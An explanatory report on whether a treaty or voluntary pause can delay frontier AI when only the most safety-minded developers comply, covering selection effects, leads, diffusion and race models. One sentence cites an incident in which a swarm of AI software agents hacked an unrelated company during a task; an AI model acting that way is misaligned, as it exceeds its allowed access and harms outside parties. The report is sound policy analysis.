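# Whether a treaty can delay AI development when only the most safety-minded parties comply

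## Why might a pause delay only the careful developers?

A pause in AI development stops the training of more capable AI models, either for a set time or until some condition is met, but people can keep using existing models. Pacing is milder, since developers slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Researchers and campaigners have argued for one or the other since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown. Under either measure, the companies and governments most willing to hold back are the ones already worried about the risks, and if only they hold back, the others can overtake them.

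### Frontier developers and the case for delay

A frontier developer is a company or state programme able to build AI models about as capable as the best that exist. In December 2026, few organisations qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. In *AI #195*, a November issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equal with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one combined benchmark score and three points behind it on another. Google and the Chinese company Alibaba also have new models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI train large models of their own. Whether all of these count as frontier developers depends on how large a gap "about as capable" allows. The definition matters because an agreement may leave out a company that then catches up.

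People who want delay fear that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building the next AI, which has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents hacked the start-up Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent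 it on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such failures.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also asked the US government for the means to slow AI if that became necessary. After Amodei's essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work all publicly agreed with him, according to *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026). President Trump responded that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists such competition and the pursuit of profit among the main obstacles. Any of these companies could slow down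 on its own, but their proposals depend on the others slowing down too.

### Who accepts a restriction

The objection that a pause would hold back the wrong people was debated at length in 2023. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that March asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible, and whether it would make matters better or worse. Nobody came forward to defend the letter's request as written.

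Alexander gives one reason in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so unless someone enforces it on those who won't cooperate, it hurts the careful companies and achieves nothing. He makes the same point about countries. If America pauses and China does not, America will be no further along when the pause ends, and China will be closer behind.

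This is a selection effect, meaning that the way a group forms makes its members unlike everybody else. Suppose that a pause costs each developer some revenue and some of its position in the race. A developer that thinks the danger grave will pay that price, and one that thinks it slight will not. A request for volunteers therefore sorts developers by how much they worry, and it changes the conduct of those whose conduct gave the least cause for alarm. (Whether the world ends up worse off than with no pause at all is a further claim, and a disputed one.)

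A pause does not appeal only to careful developers, because concern about safety is not the only reason to accept one. A country that is behind may welcome a pause because it stops the leader from advancing, and Alexander has suggested that this gives China a stronger incentive to pause than America has. The leader lacks this motive and gives up the most by stopping, so it has to value the extra safety more than what it gives up.

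A developer can avoid a pause by never agreeing to it, which is a failure of participation, or by agreeing and then breaking its word, which is a failure of compliance. People who say that "China won't stop" may mean either. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue that Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, the supporter of a pause distinguishes the two: China might refuse an agreement, or it might sign one and secretly evade it. The two failures need different remedies. Everyone can see who has refused to sign, so members can put pressure on outsiders. For instance, most participants in the 2023 debate had in mind a scheme in which member governments would stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed out. A member that cheats can keep buying chips, and the others can do nothing until they find out.

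Within a single country, the government can pass a law that binds every company, but the most careful companies may still be the only ones to comply fully. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on companies' voluntary safety policies, describes regulation with so many loopholes that it amounts to an honour system, under which the people most concerned about the risks might leave AI development altogether while the less concerned race ahead. A participant in the discussion around *Is pausing AI possible* similarly feared that the most responsible labs would obey the spirit of carelessly written laws and the least responsible would not. A company that uses a loophole need not be breaking the law. No legislature can bind countries in this way, so a state that dislikes a treaty's terms can stay out.

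### Three developers and a twelve-month pause

How much time a pause gains depends on which developers don't observe it. In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C would reach a dangerous capability 24, 27 and 33 months from now. A 12-month pause adds 12 months to the date of each developer that observes it and leaves the other dates unchanged. The world gains the difference between the earliest date with the pause and the earliest date without it.

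| Who pauses for 12 months | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | First to arrive | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 27 | 33 | A | 0 months |
| A | 36 | 27 | 33 | B | 3 months |
| B and C | 24 | 39 | 45 | A | 0 months |
| A and C | 36 | 27 | 45 | B | 3 months |
| A and B | 36 | 39 | 33 | C | 9 months |
| A, B and C | 36 | 39 | 45 | A | 12 months |

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of B and nine months ahead of C. If only A pauses for twelve months, the world gains just three months of delay, and A drops from first place to last, nine months behind B and three behind C. If B also pauses, the delay rises to nine months and C arrives first. The pause produces a full twelve months of delay only if all three developers stop.

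The delay depends on the fastest party that does not pause. If A pauses, the delay is the smaller of d and F − 24, where d is the length of the pause and F is the month in which that party arrives. If A does not pause, the delay is zero, however many others do. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to what an agreement achieves. In three of the rows above, two developers pause, and the delay is zero, three or nine months, depending on which two.

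Lengthening a pause adds less delay than one might expect if any capable developer stays outside it. If A and B had stopped for three years instead of one, C would still have arrived in month 33, and the delay would still have been nine months. With C included, it would have been 36. C is the slowest of the three, so its absence shortens the delay from a one-year pause by only three months, but it shortens the delay from a three-year pause by 27. An agreement meant to achieve a longer delay therefore has to include slower developers.

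Breaking the treaty has the same effect on the date as refusing to sign it. If all three sign but C carries on in secret, the capability arrives in month 33. A and B still expect it in month 36 and plan their safety work around that date. If B cheats instead, the capability arrives in month 27, nine months before A and C expect it.

The example assumes that followers do not learn from the leader. In practice, B probably makes some of its progress by copying A. If so, B slows down when A stops, and A's pause gains more than three months. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The example could also overstate the gain, because B might spend more or hire faster once it saw a chance to win, and then it would arrive before month 27. The example also assumes that a developer resumes exactly where it left off after a pause, and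 it measures only the delay in months, not whether the capability is safer in A's hands than in B's.

### Unilateral, partial and mutual restraint

Restraint is unilateral when one company or country holds back whatever the others do, like A in the second row of the table. It is partial when several parties hold back but at least one that could reach the frontier does not, either because it never joined or because it cheats. It is mutual only when every party able to reach the frontier has joined and complies, so restraint can still be partial under a treaty that everyone has signed.

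Many proposals combine the three. In the first step of Amodei's September plan, which Anthropic is taking alone, outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree among themselves to limit the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The last step, an attempt at coordination with authoritarian states, is the only one that would be mutual. The evaluators are meant to make later promises checkable and do not slow anything down by themselves, so Anthropic loses little of its position by taking the first step alone.

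*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to a critic in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies second. The second option is a partial agreement that only careful companies would join, so it would pause only them. How much it would achieve depends on how far behind them the next company is.

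Some leaders say they would stop only if others did too. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and added that the coordination would be hard, according to the transcript in Shapira's *Google DeepMind's Frontier AI Policy Lead Makes Controversial Sh\*tpost*.

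### What advocates ask for and what critics answer

Alexander wrote his March dialogue because he thought the public argument kept mixing these cases up. In it, a supporter of a pause proposes that America and China negotiate an agreement that each side can check and enforce. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter then goes through the objections the opponent might really have: that China would refuse or cheat, that the world would lose the benefits of AI, or that people would lose the chatbots they use now. The opponent answers each one by saying that China will race ahead while America stands still.

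The supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and Alexander backs this up with quotations from three real advocates. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the field, says it is primarily asking for an international pause under a treaty that China also has to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that no country loses by agreeing. He writes that the aim is not for his own country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at protests that spring, described a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and an international pause follows. Because the early steps are conditional, nobody has to stop alone.

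Alexander chose the three quotations himself and wrote both sides of his dialogue, so neither shows how common the confusion is. But the confusion is real and predates the dialogue. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose listed the harms she expected from a pause. She assumed a partial pause, with "pause countries" and "non-pause countries". A commenter on her essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, said she was attacking a straw man and quoted a passage warning that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible actors. David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause in the same debate, was surprised by how many opponents were against something that supporters had not proposed. The two sides therefore largely agree on the selection effect, which advocates cite as the reason for wanting a treaty.

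People were still arguing at cross purposes about a pause in 2026. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects pause proposals on the grounds that "unilateral disarmament does not work". It also considers a treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but argues that Washington could not offer the guarantees such a treaty would need. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei whether he would want one that included every relevant party.

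Critics have a better reply than the one Alexander gave them, which is that politicians may not enact what campaigners ask for. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that the most likely versions of a pause would seriously set back safety, and he addresses the argument to people who care only about catastrophic risk. A campaign for a treaty with China could end in an American moratorium and no treaty, even though the campaigners wanted something else. Because this is a prediction about politics, quoting PauseAI's demands does not refute it.

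By November 2026 Scott Alexander was arguing against a view he thought was spreading, which he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, and that employees of such companies should quit. Zvi replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that even a weak form of this is a minority position and the full form is rare. Part of SURA's appeal is disgust at the alternative. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) objects to the fallback Alexander wants to keep open, in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before careless rivals arrive. Buterin sees no practical difference between that and the plans of people who openly want to dominate. Marcus had complained in June, in *No, Anthropic did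 not call for a pause on AI development*, that Anthropic hints at the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead. A company that expects careless rivals to continue can treat that as a reason to seek an agreement that binds them, or as a reason never to stop.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends something in between. A company would stop its frontier training on terms it defines, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others did not follow. In the example above, A could stop for three months, see B carry on, and resume. It would lose its lead but still draw level with B in month 27. However, A would have to judge from the outside, within those three months, whether B was following. Irving himself warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence when they have promised to pause only if others do.

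## How much time does a party gain for the world by stopping alone?

When developer A paused alone in the example above, the world gained three months, which was A's lead over B. A lead is how long ago the leading developer was where its follower is now, and real leads vary greatly depending on who stops. OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic, so if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would probably reach the next dangerous capability about when Anthropic would have. If every American company stopped, a Chinese company would probably get there first, some months later than the American companies would have. The gain also depends on how much the followers had been copying from the leader.

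### How far behind the followers are

The narrow gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is usually measured in benchmark points, which do not convert directly into months. A single release could also reverse the two companies' order. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these two dominate progress and that the others will find it hard to catch up. He cites revenue and benchmark scores but does not estimate the gap.

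Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026. Epoch measures from public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, also from December, gives a lead of six and a half months. It quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

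Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to the frontier. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long before each leading open-weight model's release a closed model first matched its score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his results, reports lags of roughly two to six months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Amazon's Ergo was 175, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64. This method measures the lag at release, when it is smallest. The lag then grows until the next leading open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

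Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's September article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch's estimate of four months is almost the same. The gap has narrowed since 2024, but not steadily. On Mozilla's benchmark averages, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. By July 2026 they led by 3.3 points.

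### Why a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that a slowdown among democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If America slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. Amodei's limit would be right if Chinese companies could keep their present speed without an American frontier to follow, but much of that speed seems to come from following it.

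Followers benefit from diffusion, the spread of methods, models and know-how from the leader. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another and so meets less wind. The best-known form of diffusion is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. One Alibaba campaign, aimed at software engineering, involved 151 million exchanges. A follower also learns which methods work before spending anything on them. It can buy training data and practice tasks a few months later at a fraction of the price, read researchers' blog posts, or steal secrets.

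The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation shortens the American lead over China. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, the Institute calculates that this alone should put the American companies 13 months ahead, and that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remainder is consistent with the lead that Epoch observes. The evidence is thin and rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, so 13 months for a sixteenfold advantage is cautious.

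In August 2026 *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave the estimate that much of the later discussion relies on. The group put America's lead over China at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. That year is the catch-up time, or how long a developer could stand still before its follower drew level.

### Gan's model

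In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how the lead relates to the catch-up time for two countries in a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

The leader's research speed depends on how much compute it puts into research and how good its models already are, since they help with the research. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed, so compute growth alone doubles the speed about once a year. The models also improve, so that with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A leader that devotes half its compute to research finishes in 18 months but takes about 15 months to get halfway.

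The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. A wide gap leaves a lot to copy and a narrow one very little. When the leader halts, the follower therefore moves quickly at first and then slows, until only its own research carries it forward. If its research speed stays constant, the catch-up time is

T\* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

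Here G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the capability the follower's own research adds each month. The ratio u = δG₀/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then, the lead in months was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which is close to 1 when diffusion is negligible and rises as diffusion grows relative to the follower's own research.

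Gan's main case has a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. If the gap is 100 units, the follower must have been covering 16.7 units a month to stay six months behind, with 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Six months after the leader stops, the follower still has 31 units to go and is covering only 7.5 a month. At its original speed, it would already have caught up. It catches up in month 12, when it is covering 3.4 units a month.

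But the twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes both this figure and the lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. In this simple version, diffusion has to supply 80% of the follower's progress. If the catch-up time stayed at twelve months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The fuller version, in which research accelerates, gives 81%, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the gap each month. Nobody has directly measured diffusion's share of the follower's progress.

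### How far a leader can slow down

A leader that slows down without stopping still adds to the gap while the follower closes it. If the leader moves at a steady speed ν, the gap drifts towards (ν − a) / δ, so the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (ν ≥ a). If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes first. In the case above, the threshold is about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

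A leader that slows down loses some of its lead even if it stays ahead. If it drops to half its former speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 units and the catch-up time towards about seven months. A country that has slowed down for a while therefore can't halt for as long later before others catch up.

In the fuller model, the leader stays ahead if it keeps at least 0.86% of its compute in research, compared with 50% at full speed. This threshold is low because speed falls only with the square root of research compute, and because Gan assumes a weak follower, whose research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. If the leader keeps only 0.5% of its compute in research, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

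The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule well above this floor. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. In Gan's model, a leader with 5% in research keeps its lead throughout, though its catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. The takeoff period in his model ends in about month 33, which is 15 months later than at full speed. ChinaTalk also expects America to lose a good part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it, since each further step in capability takes several times the compute of the last.

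### From catch-up time to delay

Catch-up time is how long a leader can wait without losing its place. The delay the world gains can be shorter or longer than that. Suppose the leader halts for the first 12 months of the takeoff period and then resumes at full speed. By Gan's equations, it finishes in about month 23, only five months later than without the pause, because its stock of chips kept growing and it resumes with four times the compute. The world gets an extra year with AI at the starting level, but the later stages pass faster than they would have without the pause.

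The loss is smaller when the pause comes late. A nine-month pause that began in month 17 would postpone the end by more than eight months, because little work would remain for the extra chips to speed up. It would also be short enough for the leader to keep its lead, since the catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months when the leader runs at full speed. This assumes that companies keep buying chips while they are barred from using them for research. If they bought fewer, even an early pause would delay the end by more.

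A leader that never resumed would gain the world far more time. The follower would catch up in month 12, but it would then have nobody to learn from, and relying on its own research it would finish in about month 48, a delay of 30 months. Even a leader that waited 36 months would finish first, in month 39.6, although the follower would have passed its frozen models two years earlier. Zvi similarly thinks China is further behind in its ability to push the frontier forward than in its ability to follow.

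The AI Futures Project is more cautious and expects pacing by America alone to gain "at most a year or so". It assumes that America would speed up again if China were about to take the lead. A government can delay for longer than its rival needs to catch up only if it accepts second place for a while.

### What if diffusion is weaker?

Weaker diffusion can lengthen or shorten the catch-up time, depending on how much research the follower does itself. If America blocks copying and the follower's own research stays the same, the follower needs longer. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But diffusion may already be weaker than Gan assumes. Since Chinese companies are keeping pace, they would then have to be doing more of the work themselves, and a halt in America would slow them less.

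Gan tests the second possibility by keeping the follower six months behind and raising the share of its progress that comes from its own research. The catch-up times in the table are his, while the last two columns apply his equations to a leader that stops permanently when the takeoff period starts.

| Progress from diffusion at the start | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Catch-up time | Follower finishes | Delay gained |
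|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | month 48 | 30 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | month 37 | 19 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | month 31 | 13 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | month 24 | 6 months |
| None, equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | month 20 | 2 months |

If there is no diffusion and the follower had been keeping pace, the catch-up time and the world's delay both equal the six-month lead, as they did for developers A and B. The delay is much more sensitive to diffusion than the catch-up time. If diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the catch-up time falls by a quarter and the delay falls by more than a third.

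The compute figures suggest that Gan's main case overstates the leader's advantage. It assumes that the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If America has 16 times China's compute, China has about 6% of America's. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at a quarter of America's speed, close to the 0.27 in the table. The catch-up time would then be about nine months, and the smallest safe research share would rise from 0.86% to about 3%. These estimates treat American and Chinese chip-hours as equally productive. If Chinese researchers get less out of their chips, the catch-up time would be closer to Gan's twelve months.

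American companies are trying to cut off distillation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data harvested by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Users of a model that writes software can also see its code and actions, and a follower can learn from those without seeing the reasoning.

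These safeguards against distillation should show how much Chinese companies depend on American models. If distillation saves them six months, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen noticeably once it stops. If the gap stays the same, that would suggest either that some distillation is getting past the safeguards or that the companies depend on America less than Gan assumes. In the second case, an American halt would gain less time.

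### One company among three

A single company that stops alone gains the world much less time than a country does, because its nearest rivals are so close. A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three companies that start level. Each has its own compute and keeps its findings private. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it creates. A racing company would therefore accept one more month of delay only if the delay cut risk by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together.

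When they race, each devotes 50% of its compute to research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, each would devote 0.06%, and the period would last 69 months. With Gan's numbers, a company that puts a share x of its compute into research finishes in month

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)).

Cutting research from 50% to 25% therefore delays a company by only about four months, and delaying it by several years requires stopping research almost completely.

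Gan then holds one company to a lower share and lets the other two respond. The months in the table come from the formula.

| Share of the company that holds back | Rivals' share | Rivals finish | Finish if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | month 18.5 | month 28 |
| 5% | 44% | month 18.7 | month 33 |
| 0.06% | 35% | month 20 | month 69 |

A company that gives up almost all its research gains the world about two months, compared with 51 under a common rule. Its restraint achieves a larger share of the common rule's reduction in risk, 27%, by lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Most of this improvement comes from the company's own development becoming safer, since that development accounts for a third of the total danger in the model. Little of it comes from rivals slowing down.

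Even the two months depend on the size of the prize. The rivals slow down in these cases because they have less to gain from speed once one competitor has fallen far behind. If the prize is small compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so a slight slowdown by one company does not change what the others do. He also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three companies to use the common share would not hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

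The 18 months are again an input. The AI Futures Project supplied that figure, the number of companies, and the probabilities of catastrophe at full speed (75%) and under strict safety regulation (40%). Gan uses the 40% figure to infer how quickly safety research reduces the danger. He set the racing share at 50% and adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose it. The 69 months depend on these choices. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months at full speed, the common rule would stretch it to 84. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the best common share would be 0.72%, and by the formula the companies would finish in about month 48.

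The model's main omission is diffusion between the companies. If OpenAI learns from Anthropic's models, a halt at Anthropic would slow OpenAI more than this model predicts. But in Gan's model of two countries, diffusion shrinks as the follower catches up and stops when it draws level. Companies that are level may still learn something from each other, but a halt at Anthropic would probably slow OpenAI less than a halt across America would slow a Chinese company six months behind.

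## Can restraint by the careful alone increase the danger?

If one company stops alone, the world may gain only a couple of months. That is little gain for the company's sacrifice, but it does not make the world more dangerous. Critics who say that partial restraint backfires go further and claim that the world would be safer if the careful developers had kept going. This is true only if the developers who take the lead are more dangerous than the ones who gave it up, or become more dangerous because of the change.

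### How a pause could backfire

In the earlier example, developer A is three months ahead of B. If A stops for a year, B reaches the dangerous capability first. If B has also done less to make its system safe, the world gets three more months to prepare, but for a less safe system. A's safety researchers no longer have the most capable models to study, unless B lets them in. Governments that want to know what frontier models can do, and which rules would be practical, will ask B.

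In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted leakage, meaning that much of the restricted work would move to places or actors that the pause did not reach. She expected illegal labs in the pausing countries to use hardware abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety to join companies in countries without a pause, in some cases working remotely. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI research while they had a chance to get ahead. As these countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume development all at once. Chips would have improved in the meantime, so capabilities would jump. She admitted that some of these predictions were probably wrong.

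Leakage can make a pause less effective without making it harmful. If a tenth of the work covered by the pause moves abroad, the other nine tenths still stops. The pause backfires only if that tenth is more dangerous than all of the work would have been without the pause.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Danger can also rise when the developers do not differ in character. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands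 for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which is the case when s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

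s = Δ / e,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80%. (A lead of 1 would equal everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.) Halving the enmity cuts the risk at a lead of 0.2 to 60%, and removes it at a lead of 0.5.

So a leader that slows down and lets its lead shrink from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the risk from 50% to 80%. But under the same formula a longer pause can carry less risk, because the risk depends on how close the race is afterwards. If the leader gives up 0.5, the teams are level and disaster is certain. If it gives up 1.0, its rival leads by 0.5 and the risk is back at 50%. If it withdraws for good and the rival has no other competitor, the rival has no reason to skimp on safety. In the three-developer example, if A withdrew,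 B would be six months ahead of C, twice the lead that A had over B.

Fewer teams also make the race safer in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues consider. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows them all, and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83% with five teams and 67% with two. This strengthens the case for withdrawal, but only because every team in the model would be equally careful in the same position.

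### Luck, and rivals that respond

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where k is the score and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 65% of the time if m is 2 and 99.8% of the time if m is 20. In a decisive race, a small cut in safety buys a much better chance of winning, so states usually take more risk. When research depends heavily on luck, a pause that narrows the lead creates less temptation to cut corners.

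States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is on balance safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except in highly decisive races. They also describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a model of this kind, adds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A pause that lets such a laggard catch up would therefore create a second source of danger, though closing the gap between bitter enemies could make both safer.

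In none of these models can one side respond when the other stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Once the technology is dangerous enough, a firm that sees its rival stop will also stop, because a slightly larger lead is no longer worth the risk of losing all its profit. One firm can therefore halt both by visibly stopping. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably a type that never stops, both may race until disaster.

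In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), allow firms to slow down and speed up again. In their model, firms always race when the risk is low, may race or slow down together when it is moderate, and do not settle into an all-out race when it is high. In an example with moderate risk, a firm slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety research until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down too, they are worth 0.370 by the paper's formulas. On these numbers, the leader should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the rival will follow.

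In both papers, the two firms' systems are equally dangerous at the same level of capability, so one firm's restraint can't put a more dangerous developer in the lead, though it can fail to stop the other firm.

### Gan's figures for a unilateral pause

In Gan's model, the follower country is less careful than the leader and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. If both race through the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for the first 12 months, and to 27% if both do. The unilateral pause therefore achieves nearly all the benefit of the mutual one.

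The pause does so well partly because the leader moves the half of its compute that had been doing capability research into safety research, and so learns about safety 2.2 times as fast. A year at that rate would cut the danger at any later level of capability by nearly 90%. Some of this benefit is lost because the later stages pass faster after a pause, which leaves less time to learn more about safety. If the leader instead used all its compute to serve customers and did no dedicated safety research, the same pause would leave the risk at 71%.

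The follower spends the 12 months reaching the level where the leader stopped, and Gan assigns little danger to that stretch. He places three quarters of the danger of a full-speed run in the upper half of his capability scale. The leader then finishes before the follower has gone far into that half.

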